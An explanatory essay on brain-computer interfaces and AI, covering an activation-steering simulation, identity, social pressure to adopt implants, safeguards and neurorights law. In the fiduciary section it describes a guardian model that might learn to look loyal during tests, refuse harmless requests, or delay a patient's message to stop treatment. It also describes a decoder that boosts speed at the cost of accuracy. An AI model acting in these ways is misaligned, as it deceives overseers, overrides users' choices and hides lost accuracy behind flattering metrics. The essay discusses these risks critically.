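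In practice, alignment-by-integration also seems to require alignment-by-control first, because somebody has to make sure that the implant and the AI connected to it do what the user wants. If people can already do that for a very capable AI, the connection is convenient but not necessary for control. If they can't, connecting the AI to a brain gives an untrustworthy system a new way to influence its user, possibly by changing the reasons she would use to judge it.

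Proponents could limit this danger by building implants that only read the brain. The user would still receive information through her eyes and ears, and could pause to evaluate it. But such an implant would only be a faster or more convenient keyboard. The case for it depends on gains in speed and training data that the evidence so far doesn't support for healthy people. The more ambitious plans to expand the mind itself require implants that write to the brain.

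### Steering a stand-in for a brain

Nobody can ethically test what an AI system would do with broad access to a healthy person's brain. *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, a simulation study from the MIT Media Lab, uses a language model in place of the person. A second program, called an *AI-Symbiont*, reads and changes the model's internal activity while the model works on a task.

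The technique, called *activation steering*, is simple in outline. Suppose we want to make a model reason more carefully. We run it on many prompts that call for careful reasoning and many that call for careless reasoning, and record the numbers that pass through one of its layers. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, v, that roughly represents carefulness. We can then add some amount of it during a new task:

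new activity = old activity + c·v

A positive value of c pushes the model towards careful reasoning, and a negative value pushes it away. We could also push it in a direction unrelated to the task.

The model performed better when the AI-Symbiont steered it in a direction that suited the task, which the researchers call augmentation, and worse when the steering was misaligned, which they call amputation. The losses were larger than the gains. The researchers suggest that the risks of misaligned brain stimulation may substantially exceed the benefits of well-aligned stimulation.

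That asymmetry is plausible for any system that already works well. If a model gets 80 questions out of 100 right, steering can add at most 20 correct answers but can take away 80. By the same reasoning, stimulation can help more when the brain is working badly, as in Parkinson's disease, than when it is healthy. So the result, if it applies to brains at all, is a stronger argument against implants for enhancement than against implants for treatment.

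The result may not carry over to people. A researcher can read and change every number in a language model's layer, while electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons and affect them crudely. Brains also adapt to stimulation over weeks, whereas a model's parameters normally stay fixed while someone steers it. And a drop in a test score doesn't show whether a person would notice the interference or object to it. The researchers present their work as a "design provocation" and a way to anticipate risks before anyone builds such devices. It does that well, but it can't establish how large those risks would be for people.

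### Would there still be a person in control?

The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a more basic objection to merging, most fully in her 2019 book *Artificial You*. If enough of someone's brain is replaced with AI components, the result may be a different person, or no conscious person at all. Someone who merged with AI to survive its rise could then end her own life by doing so. Her successor might have her memories and sincerely report that the operation went well, so asking the successor wouldn't settle either question.

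Proponents can point out that people survive gradual changes. Someone whose cochlear implant does part of the ear's work is still the same person, and the brain itself changes throughout life. Schneider can accept all of this, because she doesn't claim to know how much change a person can survive. She argues that philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time, and that it would be reckless to risk one's existence on one of their theories being right.

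The objection doesn't apply to a device like Neuralink's, which moves a cursor but does none of the user's thinking. It is strongest against the integration needed to keep pace with a very fast AI, which would mean handing over much of the thinking. If the human part contributes very little to each decision, it's hard to see why we should call the arrangement human control, even if the original person survives.

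### Pressure to get an implant

People might get implants even if they would rather not. In a 2017 article in *Nature*, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, the philosopher Sara Goering and colleagues warned that pressure to adopt enhancing neurotechnology could change social norms and lead to new kinds of discrimination. Pugnet's warning that humans must align AI or "get left behind" is about humanity as a whole, but an employee could easily think it applies to her own career.

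Suppose ten equally good lawyers are competing for one promotion, so each has a 10% chance. An implant that speeds up legal research might raise the first adopter's chance to 25%, which gives the others a reason to get one too. Once all ten have implants, each is back to a 10% chance but has had brain surgery. Anyone who then gave up her implant alone would fall behind the other nine.

Each lawyer may have made a sensible choice that she endorses in the circumstances, but she might have preferred that nobody had the implant, and she never got to choose that. The firm's clients could still benefit from faster work. Workers have long faced similar pressure to learn new software or carry a phone, but an implant is harder to give up. Zheng and Meister note that the major companies behind retinal implants have gone out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes.

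For now, healthy people should face little pressure to get an implant, because it would make most of them slower. If implants improved, a proponent could argue for making them safe and widely available because a ban would leave everyone less able to keep up with AI, but this assumes that implanted workers can keep up. If a rival firm let its AI act without waiting for any human, even the fastest implanted lawyer would hold her own firm back. The firm would then be under pressure to stop asking for her approval, from the same competition that led her to get the implant.

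## Which safeguards would keep a brain interface under its user's control?

Ruth can't protect her autonomy by refusing an implant, because she would lose her voice, whereas a healthy lawyer who refused might lose a promotion. She has to rely on safeguards in the device and in the rules around it. These can work at several points between her brain and the outside world, starting with when the device reads her brain signals.

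### An imagined password

Most speech decoders respond when a user tries to speak. This deliberate effort signals when to decode, but it is tiring. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a decoder could use inner speech instead. Three people with severe speech impairments imagined saying sentences while the decoder wrote them out in real time. It got 14% to 33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and 26% to 54% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. The participants preferred this to trying to speak because it took less effort.

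A device that decodes inner speech might also pick up words the user wanted to keep private. One study tested this by asking two participants to count shapes of one kind in a crowded grid, without telling them to count in words. A decoder limited to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as the count went on. In another test, participants thought about prompts such as a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish, and it could not have transcribed anyone's whole train of thought.

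Kunz and colleagues then tried an imagined password. The system produced no output unless it first detected "chittychittybangbang", which few people think by accident. One participant imagined 40 sentences with the password in front and the same 40 without it. The system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials. The password needn't be secret, because only the user can think it into the device.

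Daily life would be a harder test because almost all inner speech would come without the password. In the experiment, half the sentences began with it, and the researchers set the language model's probability for the password to match. If the system wrongly unlocked for one silent sentence in 1,000, someone who thinks 2,000 sentences a day would have about two leaks a day. Forty trials are far too few to detect an error that rare. Engineers could lower the password's probability in the language model, but the device would then miss the password more often when the user wanted to speak.

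A password also controls only the device's output. The device has to keep recording to detect the password, so a user who wants real privacy needs a way to stop the recording too, such as Casey Harrell's privacy mode.

### Which brain activity to decode

*Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes that regulators let commercial devices decode only from brain areas that produce movement, unless the patient agrees to more. The essay assumes that private thoughts occur elsewhere. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* (2023) gives this assumption some support, citing evidence that imagined speech only weakly engages the areas that control articulation.

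Restricting a brain interface to motor areas wouldn't keep it from picking up inner speech. In a recent study, Kunz and colleagues had participants attempt to say, imagine, read or listen to seven short words, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. From one participant's motor cortex, a simple program identified the attempted word in 97.9% of trials and the imagined word in 72.6%. From another's, it identified the word she was hearing in 92.1%. A decoder trained only on attempted speech also decoded inner speech better than chance. The restriction would still keep a device away from regions more closely tied to memory and preference.

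Restricting the *pattern* of activity may work better. The researchers averaged a participant's brain activity over all seven attempted words, did the same for the imagined words, and took the difference. This "motor-intent" dimension, as they call it, indicates whether someone is trying to speak, whatever the word. It was present even in a man who could move only his eyes.

They used the contrast to train a decoder to ignore inner speech. In the training data, they labelled attempted sentences with their sounds and imagined sentences as silence. The decoder then handled attempted speech as well as before and mostly output nothing during imagined speech. So far they have tested it only on recordings, not in live use. A person who wants to communicate by inner speech would need something like the password instead, because this decoder would ignore what she was trying to say.

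The essay also proposes decoding the signals on the implant or a unit close to it, and sending out only the result, such as the intended speech sounds. A company or hacker who intercepted the transmission would get much less than the full recording. But if the decoder mistook a private thought for intended speech, that thought would be sent too.

### Slow down when it matters

Even a decoder that picks up only what Ruth wants to say can finish her sentence wrongly. Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, proposes that a BCI should vary how much it helps. A supervisory program, or "gate", would choose a mode of assistance at each moment:

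mode = π(E, U, S, F, G)

Here π is the rule for choosing. Its inputs are the evidence from the decoder (E), the uncertainty, including signs that the signals have changed (U), the stakes (S), the user's fatigue or effort (F), and the goals that she or her clinician has set (G). There are three modes:

- *Fast*: the system completes words or smooths movements without asking, because the user's intention is clear and little is at stake.
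- *Guarded*: the system is moderately unsure, so it shows its confidence, offers ranked alternatives or asks for a quick confirmation.
- *Slow*: the system is very unsure or a mistake could be serious, so it asks explicitly, does nothing, calls in a clinician or returns control to the user.

Nagarajan presents this as a framework for others to test and reports no experiments. It leaves each application to work out its own thresholds.

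Ruth's message "stop treatment" is a useful test case. In the earlier example, her brain signal favoured "stop" by 0.6 to 0.4, but the language prior changed the output to "start", with a probability of 0.73.

| Input | Ruth's message | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The signal only weakly favours "stop" | Slow down |
| Uncertainty | Signal and language model disagree | Slow down |
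| Stakes | The sentence decides her treatment | Slow down |
| Fatigue | She is tired, so errors are likelier but checking is harder | Check, but make it easy |
| Goals | She has asked to confirm anything about treatment | Slow down |

The gate would select the slow mode. The voice would stay silent while the screen showed "stop treatment" and "start treatment" side by side, and Ruth would pick one with her eyes. Her doctor would wait a few more seconds but would hear the option she meant.

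One way to set the thresholds is to have the system ask the user whenever the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the trouble of asking. Suppose a wrong instruction about treatment is 1,000 times as bad as the trouble of one question. With a 0.27 chance that "start" is wrong, the expected harm is 270 times the trouble of asking. At 99% confidence it would still be 10 times the trouble, and the two would be equal only at 99.9%, so the system should check a treatment decision whenever it is less confident than that. If the doubt were between "cat" and "cap" and a mistake were only twice as bad as a question, the same 0.27 chance would make the expected harm 0.54 times the trouble of asking, so the system should guess.

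The gate has to estimate the stakes from decoded words, which may be wrong. If the decoder outputs "stop the treat" instead of "stop the treatment", the gate may classify Ruth's sentence as a low-stakes remark about food. It would be safer to consider all the likely readings and use the one with the highest stakes. Ruth could also switch to a careful mode before a medical appointment. The alternatives on the screen might all be wrong too, so she needs a "none of these" button for when neither contains her "if the sickness gets worse".

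### Neuroadaptive overfitting

Nagarajan also describes how an assistant that starts out well could become worse for its user. *Neuroadaptive overfitting* occurs when a BCI adapts to its user in ways that improve short-term performance but harm her durable goals:

ΔP > 0 while ΔG < 0

P is a short-term measure, such as speed or how often the user accepts a suggestion. G is a goal that she or her clinician chose beforehand. Δ means the change as the assistance adapts.

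Suppose Ruth's decoder treats every sentence she doesn't correct as a success. She corrects fewer when she is tired, so the system learns to finish more of her sentences for her. Over six months her speed rises from 40 to 60 words a minute, but the share of sentences that match what she meant falls from 95% to 85%. The manufacturer's chart of words per minute would show a large improvement because it doesn't measure accuracy.

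If the manufacturer had set the decoder to finish too many sentences from the start, Nagarajan would call it over-assistance rather than overfitting. A company can check for a fixed fault before it sells the device, but overfitting develops during use, so someone has to keep checking for it after the sale.

The same thing could happen in rehabilitation. A robotic glove that learns to do more of the work whenever a stroke patient struggles will help her finish more exercises, but she may recover less movement because she stops making the effort that recovery requires.

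The 10-point fall in Ruth's case could have another cause, such as ageing electrodes. To separate the causes, Nagarajan suggests varying the assistance while keeping the decoded brain signals the same. Researchers could compare the decoder alone, the decoder with sentence completion, and the decoder with completion that accounts for uncertainty. They could also reduce the assistance for a while and ask users whether the output still feels like theirs.

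As Nagarajan accepts, some users will sensibly prefer speed to precision. Ruth might decide from the figures that 60 words a minute is worth the lost precision, but she should make that choice explicitly. If the system or its maker could rewrite her goals to match whatever she had got used to, checks against her durable goal would never show a loss.

### A veto that doesn't depend on the decoder

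If the wrong command gets through, the user needs a way to stop it. Clausen, Fetz and colleagues (2017) propose in *Help, hope, and hype* that every semi-autonomous device under brain control include a veto. One member of the group, Surjo Soekadar, had already built a system with a veto. It uses a motorised exoskeleton to open and close a paralysed person's hand, and the user can stop it with particular eye movements.

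An eye-movement veto works for many people who can't move their limbs or speak. One of Kunz's participants depended on a ventilator and could move only his eyes, so he could in principle have used one. People who have also lost control of their eyes would have to stop the device with a brain signal. In the University of Tübingen's *Leading neuroscientists call for ethical guidelines in the use of brain-computer interfaces* (2017), Soekadar said that signals from the scalp weren't reliable enough for this.

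Implanted electrodes give a clearer signal, but a veto that goes through the same decoder as the command may fail at the same moment. Suppose the decoder misreads 5% of commands and misses 5% of vetoes. If the two failures are independent, both happen in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If a loose connection or a tired user causes both, they could happen together in up to 5% of cases. A spoken veto would also be vulnerable to language model errors, because a model that changed "stop treatment" to "start treatment" could also change "stop" to "start".

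Engineers could reduce the overlap by using separate electrodes and a simple detector with no language model. They could also make the device stop unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue. Many lawnmowers work this way, cutting out when the user lets go of the handle. This suits a speech decoder because silence rarely hurts anyone. It is less suitable for a robotic arm, which might freeze while holding hot tea over someone's lap. A carer with a stop button could help in such cases, but on a speech device the same button would let the carer silence the user.

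A veto can also increase its user's responsibility. Clausen and colleagues point out that she might be liable for failing to use it, as a driver may be for failing to brake. This is fair if the veto works and she had time to use it. Without those conditions, a manufacturer could fit a poor veto and then blame her when it didn't help. Clausen and colleagues accept that when a device is safe and lawful to use depends on how reliable its veto is.

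They suggest recording all the relevant data continuously, as an aircraft's black box does, to help tell a malfunction from misuse. They acknowledge that this invades users' privacy and arguably discriminates against them, since nobody keeps such records on people without a BCI. A recorder could store only decoded commands and veto signals, encrypt them and overwrite them after a day or two. That would usually be enough to investigate an accident like the spilled tea, though perhaps not to explain why the decoder misread her.

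### Limits and logs for stimulators

A veto protects someone with a closed-loop stimulator less, because she may not notice a change or may not want to stop it. She depends more on limits and later checks.

*Superintelligence, Superintimate* recommends a fixed safe range of voltages, frequencies and pulse lengths. The controller could adjust the current within this range, but any attempt to go outside it would trigger a clinical review. The manufacturer would also keep every earlier version of the control program so a clinician could restore one that worked. Nagarajan adds that a stimulator should update itself cautiously and return to a safe default under uncertainty.

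Limits catch sudden errors better than slow drift. Suppose Ruth's stimulator may deliver up to 4 volts. If the controller gradually raises its usual level from 2 to 3.9 volts over a year, it never exceeds the limit. A log would show the trend, but only if someone looks at it, so her clinician should review it on a schedule and before she makes any decision she couldn't undo.

The limits restrict the current but not its effect on Ruth. Two volts might change her attitude to the drug more than three volts would change another patient's. So at each review, her clinician should repeat the comparison with what she wrote before the implant, and ask someone who knows her well whether she has changed. Restoring last year's program will return the device to its earlier behaviour, but it won't reverse decisions she has made since, and her brain may have adapted.

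The log should also show who made each change. Clausen and colleagues warn of "brainjacking", in which an attacker takes over an implant. Encryption and secure updates would help prevent this, and a log that the attacker can't alter would help the user's clinician notice an attack.

### Should the company owe loyalty to the user?

All these safeguards depend on people whose interests may differ from Ruth's. A company that earns money from her attention, for example, might not want a slow mode. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose making companies that interpret brain data *fiduciaries*, so that they would have a legal duty to put the other person's interests first, as doctors and lawyers do. They argue this is needed because Ruth can't see how the system interprets her brain signals, just as most clients can't tell whether their lawyer is doing a good job.

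One proposal would give companies that use brain data three duties. The duty of loyalty would forbid a company from using the data against the user's interests. The duty of care would require it to test and monitor the system and to support the user's ability to make informed decisions. The duty of confidentiality would limit what it may share and require the user's consent. The proposal includes draft wording that a state could add to its privacy law.

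The same duties would go into the software. A separate "guardian" model would check each action the main model proposed and block those that broke the rules. For example, the main model might detect that a paralysed man's brain is preparing to reach before he is aware of deciding to. The guardian would let the main model make the arm more responsive, but would stop it from moving the arm until he consciously intended to reach.

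Bhattacharjee and colleagues admit that the guardian could fail too. If developers train it on human feedback, it may learn to look loyal during tests. It could also refuse so many harmless requests that the device becomes useless.

Loyalty is harder to define when a user's interests and her wishes differ. A guardian might calculate that Ruth would live longer on the drug and delay her message that she wants to stop. The delay would be meant for her good, but it would take the decision away from her. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest letting users overrule the system. An optional override would be too weak for a device that speaks for someone. To be loyal, such a device should say what she means, even when her doctor thinks she is wrong.

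### Binding rules and voluntary ones

Fiduciary duties for brain interfaces are still a proposal. The rules that already exist differ in whether anyone can enforce them.

Chile has gone furthest, amending Article 19 of its constitution in 2021 to require the law to give special protection to brain activity and the information derived from it. Cornejo-Plaza (2024) describes the first major test, a case Guido Girardi brought against Emotiv, a San Francisco company whose Insight consumer headset records electrical activity from the scalp. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data. ArentFox Schiff's *Neural Rights* reports that the court also told the public health institute and the customs service to make sure the headset complied with the law.

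The ruling left some matters open. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* notes that in 2024 the health authority concluded that the headset didn't fall under the ordinary rules for medical devices. The case concerned stored data and didn't decide what a decoder may do with a signal while someone is using the device.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology covers much more, from a device's design to its disposal. UNESCO says its 194 member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2025. It is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* points out, although Smedley (2025) makes it sound like a treaty by writing that it "entered into force" on 12 November. A patient can't sue a company for ignoring it, but governments may use it when they write their own laws.

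In the United States, implants need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, the FDA requires makers of learning systems to specify which settings the software may change by itself and which changes need new authorisation. Privacy protection depends largely on state law. California classes neural data as sensitive personal information, which lets consumers limit some uses of it. Colorado added neural data to its privacy law in 2024.

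China's medical regulator likewise has to approve an implant before a company can sell it, as it did with NEO. The country's general privacy law requires separate consent for sensitive information, including medical data. The science ministry's 2024 ethical guidelines for BCI research call for informed consent and respect for participants, but they are not law.

| Measure | Binding? | Main concern |
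|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution and the Emotiv ruling | Yes, in Chile | Brain data and mental integrity |
| US device rules | Yes | Safety and effectiveness |
| California and Colorado privacy laws | Yes, for the companies they cover | Use of neural data |
| China's device and privacy laws | Yes | Safety, and consent for sensitive data |
| China's research guidelines | No | Conduct of research |
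| UNESCO's Recommendation | No | The whole life of a device |
| Fiduciary duties for brain interfaces | Not yet law | Loyalty to the user |

The binding rules mostly protect a user's data and physical safety. A decoder could satisfy them and still finish Ruth's sentences too eagerly, unless a regulator treated a wrong sentence as a safety problem. (The EU's AI Act does require human oversight of high-risk systems, though its duties for medical devices don't yet apply.)

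### Are new rights necessary?

Some lawyers think existing rights are enough. International human rights law already protects privacy and freedom of thought, and the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz argued in 2022 that developing these rights would be better than inventing a new family of "neurorights". New rights can also be too broad. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want stronger protection but warn against treating all neural data alike, because a crude scalp recording may reveal little more than other personal data.

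The Emotiv case partly supports this objection, because a European in Girardi's position could have asked the company to delete his data under ordinary privacy law. Defenders of Chile's amendment can reply that it let companies and judges know in advance that brain data deserve protection, without waiting for a court to extend an older right to cover them.

Freedom of thought gives Ruth a strong claim against a government that reads her mind, but the more important gap for her is that it doesn't specify how sure a decoder must be before it speaks for her. A new constitutional right wouldn't specify that either. Technical standards and conditions for device approval could, for instance by requiring manufacturers to report how often the language model overrides a clear signal and to test the veto separately from the decoder.

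### When the company is gone

All these duties assume that the company still exists to carry them out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that surgeons removed an Australian woman's seizure-predicting implant after its manufacturer collapsed. She described the removal as "taking away a part of me". Her description may have been close to literally true under Hernández-Orallo and Vold's account of AI extenders.

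Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that rules about data come too late for such a patient. Deleting her recordings, the remedy in Chile, wouldn't restore the warnings.

If Ruth's manufacturer went out of business, her decoder might keep working for a while. But if its language model ran on the company's servers, she could lose her voice the day someone switched them off. Even if all the software ran in her home, someone would have to retrain the decoder as the signals changed. Her stimulator would eventually need a new battery, and if it stopped without warning, her depression could return.

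The company has to prepare for its possible closure while it still has money. A regulator could require it to pay into a fund for maintaining the device and, if the patient wants, removing it. The company could also deposit its software and technical documents with an independent body, which would release them to hospitals if the company closed. Standard connectors and batteries would let another manufacturer take over. UNESCO's Recommendation extends to the disposal of devices, but it can't make a bankrupt company pay.

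Before surgery, Ruth should know who will look after the implant in ten years and whether anyone could remove it without her agreement. If the company can't tell her, it is asking her to rely on an implant to speak when it may not be able to keep that implant working.
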